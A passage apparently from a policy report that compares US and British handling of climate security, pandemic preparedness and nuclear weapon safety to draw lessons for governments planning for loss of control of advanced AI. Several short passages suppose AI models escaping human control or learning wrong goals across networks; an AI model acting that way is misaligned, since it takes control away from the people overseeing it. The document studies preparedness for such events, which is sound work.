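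The agencies had no climate scientists of their own, so they took mid-range projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Two research centers used these to estimate the effects on water, coasts and general vulnerability in about 60 countries. Regional specialists judged how well each country would cope, and intelligence analysts then worked out what this meant for the United States. The analysts concluded that climate change alone was unlikely to make any state fail before 2030, but would worsen poverty, social tensions and weak government.

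Agencies with few AI specialists could copy this method, but they would have trouble finding a projection to start from. Climate analysts started from one that governments had reviewed and accepted, and Fingar admitted how much depended on it: "If that is wrong, then what follows is wrong." The nearest counterpart for AI, the international safety report by Bengio and colleagues, contains no mid-range forecast of lost control.

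Congress also put climate change into the Pentagon's regular planning. The defense act for fiscal 2008 required the Pentagon to consider it in the next Quadrennial Defense Review, then its main public statement of strategy. The 2010 review called climate change a possible "accelerant of instability or conflict". In the defense act it passed in 2017, a Republican Congress declared climate change a direct threat to national security and ordered the Pentagon to identify its most vulnerable bases. Forty-six House Republicans helped defeat an attempt to remove the provision, and Trump signed the act. The Pentagon reported in January 2019 that about two-thirds of the 79 bases it had examined were vulnerable to recurrent flooding, but it left out the ranking Congress had requested.

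The agencies published their most thorough work, the first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, in October 2021. It was a more authoritative kind of document than the 2008 assessment and covered the period to 2040. It warned that countries would argue over who should cut emissions, and it identified 11 countries as especially vulnerable. The Pentagon published a climate risk analysis the same day and promised to include climate in its strategies and war games.

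The 2008 requirement worked partly because officials had to write the defense review anyway. For advanced AI, Congress instead created a steering committee without its own staff or budget. An order to cover loss of control in the next defense strategy would be harder to ignore, though officials could still satisfy it with a vague paragraph.

### Repair bills

Fingar had warned in 2008 that storm surges threatened coastal bases, and in October 2018 Hurricane Michael struck Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. It damaged nearly every building, and the Air Force expected to spend about $5 billion on rebuilding, more than three times the $1.4 billion threshold for a national-level event. Five months later, floodwater covered about a third of Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command responsible for nuclear forces. Early repair estimates were around $650 million, and later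 ones were higher.

Officials could cite the cost of storm damage in budget requests, even though nobody can attribute the whole cost of a particular storm to climate change. The Department of Defense's *Climate Adaptation Plan 2024–2027* (2024) puts the department's losses from extreme weather at tens of billions of dollars over the previous decade.

Under President Joe Biden, the Pentagon's requests for climate spending rose from $617 million for fiscal 2022 to $3.1 billion for 2023 and $5.1 billion for 2024. The 2024 figure was only about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's total request, and it included work with other benefits, such as more reliable power for bases. Part of the increase may therefore reflect what officials chose to count as climate spending.

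Agencies didn't wait for a precedent to start planning for climate change. They studied the hazard, wrote it into strategy and warned about coastal bases years before the disaster at Tyndall, but they seem to have needed a disaster before they spent much. According to E&E News' *Inside one naval base's battle with sea-level rise*, a Navy officer told reporters in 2016 that the huge naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, had built nothing specifically in response to rising seas, although the area flooded regularly. He added that the problem wasn't weakening the Navy's ability to wage war.

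AI has not yet caused the military a loss comparable to the damage Hurricane Michael did to Tyndall Air Force Base in 2018. The AI incidents of 2026 left the military with no repair bill, so an official who asks for money to prevent a loss of control can't point to what the last one cost.

### Adapting to the hazard without preventing it

Most of this work concerned adapting to climate change. According to an article published by E-International Relations, the Navy's position was that elected leaders should decide how the nation responded to the causes of climate change while the Navy kept its forces ready. The 2008 intelligence assessment did not address ways to cut emissions, but Fingar told Congress that climate policies might affect American security even more than the physical effects of climate change. Representative Edward Markey suspected the White House of inserting this idea, but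 Fingar denied it, according to the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (2010).

The sharpest conflict came in 1997, when governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The Pentagon told the White House that a 10 percent cut in its fuel use would, for example, reduce Air Force flying by 210,000 hours a year and leave fighter and bomber crews unable to stay fully ready for combat. According to Crawford, the Pentagon accepted that warming might be a serious long-term threat but insisted on a national security provision in the treaty.

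The National Security Archive (2022) reports that the Pentagon prevailed within the government despite concerns at the State Department. Officials also saw a political advantage in exempting military operations and training from climate policy. According to one internal memo, the uniformed services would then publicly vouch for the policy, which would neutralize most attacks on the issue.

Historians disagree about how broad the Pentagon's exemptions were. Crawford writes that most military emissions escaped reporting. *National security and climate change* (2022), published in Environment, Law, and History, quotes Burkely Hermann, who found the exemptions narrower than the Pentagon had wanted. They covered international operations that the United Nations had authorized or that were consistent with its charter.

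The department later did more about its own emissions, and its 2024 plan aimed for net-zero bases and vehicle fleets. It still justified this by its existing missions, since more efficient equipment needs less fuel, and an enemy can attack fuel convoys. The Pentagon accounted for 56 percent of the federal government's emissions, according to Jacobin's *The US Military Has Long Stood in the Way of Climate Change Action* (2022), but Crawford's figure of 51 million metric tons for 2019 is less than 1 percent of the national total. Even drastic cuts by the armed forces would barely have slowed global warming, so it was reasonable for them to concentrate on adaptation.

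This excuse is weaker for AI, because a defense ministry that lets a model control part of its network creates that particular risk itself and could avoid it by refusing. If agencies treat AI as they treated climate change, they will accept backup systems and shutdown drills more readily than limits on what a model may do. Those measures would help with a bounded loss of control, but nobody could adapt to a strict one.

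### Critics from two directions

Some critics think the security framing made climate change a military matter. Crawford argues that armed forces expecting climate wars will prepare for them, which alarms their neighbors and burns more fuel. Arctic governments have settled questions about pollution and rescue through the Arctic Council, a forum of the region's states, but military planners tend to describe melting ice as the start of a contest. The link between climate and war is also uncertain. A group of leading experts estimated that climate influenced 3 to 20 percent of armed conflicts in the previous century.

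Defenders can reply that much of the practical work had little to do with fighting. Moving a power station above flood level and planning disaster relief threaten nobody. The CNA officers also recommended that the United States help stabilize the climate, which the armed forces could not do alone. Crawford's objection is stronger where planners assume that a shared hazard will produce enemies. The same problem could arise with AI if agencies treated a rival's unsafe project mainly as a target for sabotage.

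Other critics feared that climate work would distract the armed forces. At the 2008 hearing, the Republican representative Darrell Issa called the assessment a "dangerous diversion" at a time when the agencies were short of analysts to track terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. The Heritage Foundation's *How Prioritizing Climate Change Could Weaken America’s Military* made a similar argument about near-term threats but acknowledged that the Pentagon had decades of experience with environmental problems.

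Climate spending is only 0.6 percent of the budget, so a large diversion of money is implausible. Diversion of attention is harder to measure, and every new priority competes for senior officials' limited time. But outside scientists did much of the work for the 2008 assessment, which kept the demand on analysts low. Hurricane damage can also prevent a base from launching aircraft against near-term threats.

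### The reversal since 2025

The second group of critics prevailed in Washington. In March 2025 Hegseth wrote on social media that his department "does not do climate change crap". The Pentagon canceled climate research and told its components to remove the subject from their mission statements, although they could still assess weather risks and strengthen bases.

In 2025, the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment left out climate change for the first time in over a decade. When Senator Angus King asked whether the problem had been solved, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said the assessment focused on the most extreme and critical direct threats. She denied telling the agencies to avoid the subject, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). Later that year, her office gutted the National Intelligence Council unit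 that covered climate and the environment, and she accused the unit of pursuing a political agenda.

The 2026 assessment left climate change out again. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) said it had focused on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year. That short horizon makes any slow-moving hazard less likely to be included, but it can't fully explain the omission, because the agencies warned in the 2019 assessment, during Trump's first term, that climate change would probably fuel competition for resources and social discontent (Sikorsky, 2026). Erin Sikorsky, a former intelligence officer who directs the Center for Climate and Security, told Axios she feared a "chilling effect" on officers who would now see that such warnings were unwelcome. If she is right, career incentives can suppress a warning even after an agency has given it for years.

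The political leadership had changed, but the hazard was no less serious and the agencies' basic missions were the same. Neither the expensive damage at Tyndall and Offutt nor two decades of official studies protected the work. Concern about losing control of AI could be just as fragile if it came to be associated with one party.

Allied governments have continued to treat climate change as a security threat. Germany published an intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024, and Britain released a report on nature, biodiversity and security in early 2026. NATO adopted a climate and security action plan in 2021 and later promised to cut its own emissions to net zero by 2050. That promise covers the alliance's headquarters, staff and shared equipment but not its members' armed forces, so it leaves out most military emissions.

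In the United States, some of the practical work continues under other names. In *El Nino is a threat indicator*, published in July, Conger (2026), a former Pentagon official, urged the Pentagon to prepare for a forecast El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world. Conger argued that the armed forces must operate in the weather they get, whatever anyone thinks about long-term trends. *90 Days No Help* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by October the military was planning new nuclear reactors and other infrastructure to keep bases running in any crisis. A base with its own power supply would be better prepared for a hurricane as well as an attack.

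The new names protect equipment better than they protect analysis. Sikorsky observes that the 2026 threat assessment describes the Arctic as increasingly "accessible" without explaining why. An analyst who can't discuss the cause will struggle to estimate how much ice will be left in 2040. If research on controlling AI survived only as work on reliability, agencies might likewise keep buying backup systems while nobody studied why a model had learned the wrong goal.

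## Historical comparison: pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Unlike climate change, pandemics stayed on the American list of official threats for the two decades before COVID-19. Presidents called infectious disease a security problem, intelligence officials warned about it repeatedly, and Britain ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest risks. The United States and Britain were still badly unprepared in early 2020.

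### From a directive to a playbook

In June 1996 President Bill Clinton set a national policy on emerging diseases such as Ebola. The White House's *Addressing the Threat of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (1996) described them as one of the most significant health and security challenges in the world. The policy expanded the Pentagon's mission to include disease surveillance, research and response abroad, with help from three domestic and six overseas laboratories. Civilian agencies led the work, and the National Security Council's one listed task was to ensure that any new screening and quarantine rules also supported counterterrorism.

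In January 2000, the intelligence agencies published *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000), an estimate covering the next 20 years. Noah and Fidas called disease a "nontraditional threat" and tied it to traditional concerns, including sick troops and unstable governments. They cited expert opinion that the next major disease to threaten the United States might be one nobody had yet identified, and they thought an effective global surveillance system was probably at least a decade away. COVID-19 began spreading at the end of the period the estimate covered.

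Large sums followed in 2005, when a deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia and Hurricane Katrina had just exposed the government's weakness in emergencies. President George W. Bush announced a national influenza strategy that November, and Congress provided about $6 billion within a year. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 put an assistant secretary in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in charge of preparedness. It also created an office to help companies develop vaccines and drugs.

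After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, President Barack Obama's staff set up a global health directorate in the National Security Council and wrote a guide for their successors. The *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* lists questions to ask, officials to consult and decisions to make. The armed forces also had plans. USNORTHCOM, the command that defends North America, wrote *Pandemic Influenza and Infectious Disease Response*, which covers everything from a local outbreak to a pandemic.

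The director of national intelligence included pandemics and other health hazards in every annual threat assessment from 2009 to at least 2016, according to *Global Health and the Future Role of the United States*. In January 2019, the director again warned that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak, as *Warnings Unheeded, Again* recounts. The government also had an office, analysts, military plans and a place in the budget for pandemics, so it had done far more to prepare for them than it has for loss of control of AI.

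### Anthrax and influenza

Spending on biological threats is a fairly direct test of whether agencies prioritize dangers that come from an enemy, because some germs could spread either naturally or in an attack. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could buy a product only if Homeland Security had found that the agent it countered was a "material threat". HHS used the program to buy Ebola vaccines and treatments in 2017, which it could do because Homeland Security had already judged Ebola a potential weapon.

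Before COVID-19, US funding and planning for health emergencies favored deliberate attacks over natural pandemics. In fiscal 2019, BioShield, which buys medical countermeasures against such attacks, received $735 million, while HHS's pandemic influenza program received about $260 million. The New York Times found in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the national medical stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million for most of the previous decade. Twelve of the 15 national scenarios that guided emergency planning after September 11 involved attacks. HHS used the scenarios to write its response playbooks, which covered pandemic influenza along with anthrax, plague, smallpox and radiological devices.

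But Congress provided more money for influenza in 2005 and 2006 than it budgeted for BioShield's first decade. It could evidently spend heavily on a natural disease when the disease was in the news. Its funding for defenses against attack was steadier than its funding for natural outbreaks, which came mostly in bursts after a scare.

Factors other than an enemy could also explain the difference. Hospitals buy masks and flu vaccine every year, but hardly anyone except the government buys anthrax vaccine, so a manufacturer needs a guaranteed customer. Anthrax also had a recent precedent, and the vaccine's maker lobbied hard. The two kinds of spending also overlap. PCAST (2016), the president's council of science advisers, noted that disease surveillance, response and recovery help against both attacks and natural outbreaks.

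During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile's managers sent out about 100 million masks, including roughly three-quarters of their N95 respirators, and never replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million medical N95s and 30 million surgical masks. HHS estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks in a year.

Replacing the masks would probably have cost less than six months of anthrax vaccine, since even an N95 then cost less than a dollar. The managers had a tight budget and prioritized products they couldn't easily buy in an emergency. That was reasonable until every country needed masks at once. Even 100 million more masks would have covered only about 3 percent of the estimated need, so the country also had to be able to make them quickly.

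### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, HHS tested the country's pandemic plans in a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists catch a new influenza virus in China and fly home with it, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case, when the forecast was 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalizations and 586,000 deaths in the United States. COVID-19 later killed more than 1.1 million Americans.

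The exercise exposed several gaps:

- **Authority.** National plans made HHS the lead agency, but it had no power to assign work to other departments, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can after a hurricane.
- **Money.** HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately. The disaster relief law didn't define a pandemic as a major disaster, so FEMA's relief fund would probably be unavailable.
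- **Supplies.** The United States couldn't make enough vaccines, masks, needles or syringes, and other countries would buy up whatever was available abroad.
- **Information.** HHS and FEMA used different computer systems and each sent its own briefings to the National Security Council, which left participants unsure which ones were official.

HHS had designed the exercise because the government had struggled to respond to the 2009 influenza, Ebola and Zika, when FEMA was not in charge. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness, signed the summary of its findings on December 9, 2019. Later that month, doctors in Wuhan identified a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

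No government could have built a mask industry in a few weeks. Choosing who was in charge took only a decision, but officials did not settle it until the pandemic had begun. In March 2020, President Donald Trump used the disaster relief law, and the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA. A government that names a lead agency to respond to a loss of control of AI could repeat the mistake unless that agency has the authority to give orders to the Pentagon and money it can spend on the first day.

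### The office that closed in 2018

In May 2018, the White House removed Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, the head of the health directorate, and merged the directorate with two others. Critics later blamed this decision for the slow response to COVID-19. Beth Cameron, who had led the directorate under Obama, said that Trump "dissolved" it and that this significantly hampered the response (CNN, 2020).

Tim Morrison ran the merged office for a year and defended it in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*. Morrison (2020) wrote that the council's staff had grown to nearly 400 and that even members of the Obama administration considered it too large. He argued that combining the experts made the team stronger because health, arms control and weapons terrorism overlapped, and that later staff cuts did not affect biodefense. The merged team also drafted the *National Biodefense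 Strategy* of 2018, which covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

Both Cameron and Tim Morrison were defending offices they had led. A more independent criticism came in June 2018, well before COVID-19, from J. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (2018), he acknowledged that Ziemer's staff had stayed in the White House but warned that no senior official was clearly in charge of the next outbreak and that coordination among agencies would suffer.

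The events of early 2020 support part of Tim Morrison's defense, because the reorganization didn't stop the White House from noticing the danger. The merged office received intelligence reports in early January predicting that the virus would spread to the United States. Within weeks it was raising options such as keeping people home from work and shutting down cities as large as Chicago, according to *The "Red Dawn" Group*, a repost of a New York Times investigation.

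The reorganization may have reduced the experts' influence. CNN reported that the official who took over Ziemer's subjects had less authority than he did. A more senior official might have got the president to act sooner, but Trump might also have ignored or fired that person. According to Just Security's *Timeline of the Coronavirus Pandemic and U.S. Response*, Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, had been enthusiastic about the playbook. He lost his job in April 2018. The confusion that HHS found in its exercise also came largely from directives and plans written before the merger. The reorganization probably made a weak system somewhat weaker, but nobody can say how many deaths it caused.

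Intelligence agencies also struggled to influence policymakers. A small medical intelligence center inside the Pentagon warned early, but the House Intelligence Committee found that it lacked the standing to get the attention of the White House or Congress. Agencies sent classified warnings in January and February 2020 while the president and lawmakers played down the threat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intelligence officials' early alarms about possible pandemic went unheeded* (2020).

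Some of the first warnings in the White House came from officials who were hawkish on China and eager to blame it. Their warnings did not lead to quick action even with a rival to blame, which counts against a simple version of the idea that agencies respond only to enemies. The committee still thought an enemy would have made a difference afterward, writing that if a terrorist attack had killed as many people, "we would have moved mountains" to prevent another.

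### Britain and the wrong disease

Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible civil emergencies, gave pandemic influenza a leading place from its first edition in 2008. The 2017 edition estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It listed other new infectious diseases separately and suggested that an outbreak of one might kill up to 100 people. COVID-19, one of these other diseases, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

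In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with one. By June 2020, officials had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations. The government had paused some of the work so that it could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, a danger with a fixed date.

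British health officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated the arrival of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), and participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. The government knew enough to prepare for more than influenza, but it did not change its main strategy in response to this smaller exercise.

Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and that officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. The strategy put too little emphasis on preventing a disease from spreading, and Britain had no system for testing, tracing and isolating that it could expand quickly. Advisers were not free enough to dissent, and ministers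 didn't challenge them enough.

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. Its high ranking may have contributed to this confidence, since officials could point to a strategy, a register and a series of exercises. Hallett acknowledges that elected politicians must choose between preparing for an event that may never happen and dealing with existing problems. She nevertheless wants governments to prepare for such emergencies much as they would for a threat from a hostile state.

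Plans for handling a loss of control of AI could fail as Britain's pandemic plans did. A ministry might rehearse switching off one faulty model on one network, then face the same fault in every copy of a model used by hospitals, banks and its own forces. Planners would need scenarios that differ in how the problem spreads, because a longer plan for the first case would help little with the second.

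### After COVID-19

If institutions neglected hazards mainly because they lacked a precedent, the United States should have stayed well prepared after COVID-19. At first it did increase its preparations. In 2022 Congress, with bipartisan support, required the White House to create an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened in 2023 and grew to more than 20 experts, according to *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, a Think Global Health article by a former leader of the office. The office worked on bird flu, mapped federal spending on vaccines and treatments, and helped replenish the national stockpile.

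Trump's second administration inherited six of the office's staff in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned in July. That left the White House without a senior official responsible for pandemics, although the law still required the office. This was five years after COVID-19 reached the United States. Voters tend to reward disaster relief and not preparedness, so the president had little reason to fear political consequences.

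Other parts of the system also shrank. In August 2025 HHS canceled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed fastest against COVID-19. *The CDC director's job just got a lot more complicated* (Madad and Bhadelia, 2026) describes deep workforce cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials told staff at the government's infectious disease research institute to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

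The government began some rebuilding in 2026, after measles, hantavirus and a large Ebola outbreak in Congo had tested it. In July the White House put Sara Brenner, a health official, in charge of the pandemic office and brought a second specialist back to the National Security Council. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* quotes a former official who said nobody could run the office "as an army of one". The White House replied that three of its councils were handling preparedness together. Its spokesman also cited the government's aid, evacuations and travel restrictions in response to Ebola, according to News Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2026). The same article quotes an expert who expects the country to do worse in the next pandemic than it did against COVID-19.

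Britain has kept more of its attention on the problem. In the autumn of 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far, after Hallett recommended holding one at least every three years.

Fear of an attack now gives Washington another reason to rebuild its pandemic defenses. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which relays a Washington Post report from August 2026, says officials are working on defenses against germs that attackers might design with AI. OpenAI has briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on the danger. This fits the idea that agencies respond more readily to an enemy, but the same administration had earlier broken up intelligence and homeland security teams that watched for biological attacks. It had also reopened the pandemic office because of Ebola, which no enemy had spread.

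The administration has also taken formal steps to prevent laboratory accidents. In May 2025, Trump paused federally funded research that could make germs more dangerous and ordered that new safety rules be written within months. More than a year later, NOTUS reported that the rules were still unfinished. A former official attributed the delay to constant turnover among the people responsible for writing them.

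## Historical comparison: nuclear accidents and accidental war

Unlike storms and viruses, nuclear accidents endanger a government through its own weapons, and since the 1950s American officials have had to treat their arsenal as a hazard as well as a deterrent. They have also tried to prevent accidental war, which is war started by a false alarm, a malfunction or an unauthorized act rather than by a decision to attack. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident and no false alarm has started a war, so this is probably the best record security institutions have with a danger that can arise without an enemy. But engineers took about two decades to eliminate some known faults, and luck played a part in avoiding several disasters.

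### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. In the first bombs, crews kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers gave up this protection in the late 1950s, when they began to seal the nuclear material inside, as the Sandia engineer Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. A sealed weapon was ready to use immediately, but only switches and similar parts kept electricity from its detonators.

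A nuclear weapon must always work when its use is authorized and never detonate otherwise. These requirements conflict because every safety switch is one more part that can fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a switch closes by mistake in one crash out of 1,000 and fails to close in one authorized strike out of 1,000. If designers put two independent switches in a row, both must close by mistake for a crash to set off the weapon, so that risk falls to one in a million. But either switch can now block an authorized strike, which raises the chance of a dud to about two in 1,000.

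In the late 1950s, Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, wanted missile warheads to stay unarmed until sensors detected that they were in flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. This concern was reasonable, because in the 1960s a faulty safety mechanism made the Navy doubt that many of its Polaris missile warheads would explode.

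Making a warhead safer can also reduce a weapon's range or payload. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an explosive that does not detonate in most fires and crashes holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind. A warhead that uses it is therefore heavier for the same yield.

At first, officials mostly denied that there was much to trade off. In 1958 a briefer told President Dwight Eisenhower that the chance of a sealed weapon detonating by accident "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A franker Sandia study the next year described nuclear safety as "playing percentages". It warned that an accident could provoke a public and diplomatic reaction that would cripple military readiness, or might be mistaken for the start of a war.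 Both warnings presented accidents as a threat to the military's mission, much as the phrase "threat multiplier" later presented climate change.

Accepting a safety device also meant admitting that one's own people made mistakes. The National Security Archive (2022) reports that when Sandia's managers described their new flight sensors to the Air Force as "goofproofers", officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

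### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out safety pins that the crew would normally have to release, and one bomb went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Its parachute opened and it landed almost intact. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. The Sandia engineer Parker Jones later pointed out that bombers had flown with the same type of switch in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error.

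The second bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside, so the bomb could not fire. The accident badly frightened Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, according to Weaver.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker plane during refueling over Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and seven crew members died. When two of its four bombs hit the ground, their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. American teams removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and the Navy searched until April for a bomb that had fallen into the sea.

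Two years later another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, and spread plutonium from all four of its bombs. The bomber had been watching the base's radar station, which would give early warning of a Soviet missile attack. The Air Force kept a plane there around the clock so that its crew could report whether an attack had knocked the station out. If the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost contact with the station and the plane at the same moment, as it would in a surprise attack, so a flight meant to prevent a false alarm could have caused one. The Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert the day after the crash.

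### Locks and limits

In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft guarded by only a few Americans. A weapon with such a lock (a "permissive action link") will not arm until someone enters a code. The locks were meant to stop a person, whether a soldier, an ally or a thief, from using a weapon without authorization. Some officers still resented them. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that a Livermore physicist, Marv Gustavson, could not get clearance for an official visit to NATO sites in 1968, which people openly attributed to his continuing support for such controls.

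Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, also describes how officials arrived at a numerical limit for accidents. A typical requirement in the 1960s allowed a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation but did not specify whether this applied to each weapon, each year or the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the political problem. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons,

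10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

No politician could defend a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Walske and Sandia's engineers settled on one in a billion over each weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, which gave

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

For an accident such as a crash or fire, the limit was a one-in-a-million chance for each weapon exposed. Walske issued both limits on March 14, 1968. The real arsenal was about three times as large as in the calculation, so even if every weapon had met the limits, a risk of about one in 33,000 would have remained. The limits were based on a judgment of what the public would tolerate, and nobody had measured whether existing weapons met them. In his covering letter, Walske wrote that he expected no increase in development time or cost.

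The timing helps test the idea that institutions need a precedent. Walske issued the limits less than two months after the Thule crash, but discussions had begun in 1967, before the crash. Thule may have sped up those discussions, and the earlier accident at Palomares had already led to a review of weapon safety.

Sandia set up its safety department that July, and its engineers soon found they could not calculate whether a weapon met the limit, so they burned and crushed components instead. Circuit boards that should have blocked electricity could melt and short to other parts, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers responded by designing weapons to fail safely without anyone having to predict the accident. One part, a "strong link", lets the arming signal through only if it receives a complex pattern that a fire or short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce.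 Another, a "weak link", is essential to detonation and stops working in a fire before the strong link can fail.

Not everyone followed the written limit. In the early 1970s, Stevens briefed the Army's safety committee on a new missile defense system, and the committee's chairman called one of Stevens's proposals irrelevant because the committee didn't recognize numerical limits. Walske, who attended the briefing, then ordered a special assessment, in which a Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could activate the launch circuits of the system's Sprint missile. The Army corrected the fault.

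### Two decades for a repair

The new safety design was ready by 1972, but it went mainly into new weapons. In 1973 Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, concluded that the older bombs on alert aircraft were a serious risk. His vice president, Glenn Fowler, presented the case to Sandia's top managers in February 1974, and they rejected it. Some argued that asking for repairs would imply that Sandia had been imperfect. Others said that new weapons would soon replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research.

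Fowler wrote to the government anyway that November. He recommended repairing or retiring seven types of weapon and replacing four more, and keeping them off alert in the meantime unless national security absolutely required it. Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions" in the form of further studies. Two senior officials were angry when they saw the burned circuit boards. By 1990 Sandia's staff had given the briefing to about 5,000 people.

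Stevens was an advocate in this dispute, and the officials he criticizes might describe it differently. But other evidence supports his account of the delay. A presidential task group found in 1985 that engineers had identified the technical fixes in 1973 but that nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984. The group called this "distressing". Only half the weapons in the stockpile had the modern safety system in 1990, according to Weaver.

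Sandia could only advise, because the armed forces held the weapons and repairs competed with new weapons for money. The lack of a disaster also weakened the engineers' case. In the late 1970s, the National Security Archive reports, senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, they had time to commission more studies and wait for better weapons. But in 1991 the government canceled the successor to the short-range SRAM-A, one of the missiles that worried Sandia most.

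Careers and good relations also mattered. In 1989 Sandia's departing president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter of concern about the SRAM-A, but he softened the wording and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had proposed, to stay on good terms with the office that supervised the laboratory. Nobody answered it. Weeks later Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing, and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary, James Watkins. Peurifoy's boss at first refused to let him go to Washington to help brief Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney.

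The dispute became public in May 1990, when the Washington Post reported on it. At a Senate hearing that month, the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut official assurances that every weapon was now safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert bombers in June and made the removal permanent in December.

The House Armed Services Committee published its expert panel's report the same month. The panel, led by the physicist Sidney Drell, wanted "red teams" of specialists from outside each design team to look for dangers and have direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted officials to have to show that a weapon was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. It warned that the existing safety groups had a career conflict of interest, because the service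 that would use the weapon always supplied the chair and usually most of the members.

The Los Alamos Study Group is a critic of the weapons program, but its *Nuclear Weapons Safety* later concluded that the government had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. Much of the improvement came from retiring old weapons. The engineers had had good evidence since the mid-1970s, but their advice became much easier to follow when the Cold War ended. This suggests that rivalry had delayed the repairs, even though officials had long acknowledged the hazard.

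### What 32 accidents can show

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If the accidents were independent and each had the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of at least one explosion was 1 − (1 − *p*)^32.

| Chance in each accident | Chance of at least one explosion in 32 accidents |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.003 percent |
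| One in 1,000 | 3 percent |
| One in 100 | 28 percent |
| One in 10 | 97 percent |

If the weapons had met the 1968 limit, these accidents never put the country in much danger. If the odds were instead one in 100, the overall risk was about two in seven.

The calculation is only illustrative, because the accidents were not alike. In many of the early accidents, the bomb did not contain its core, so the chance of a nuclear explosion was zero. At Goldsboro it was surely far higher than one in a million. Some crashes involved several weapons, and weapons with the same type of switch shared its faults. Most of the accidents also happened before the 1968 limit existed.

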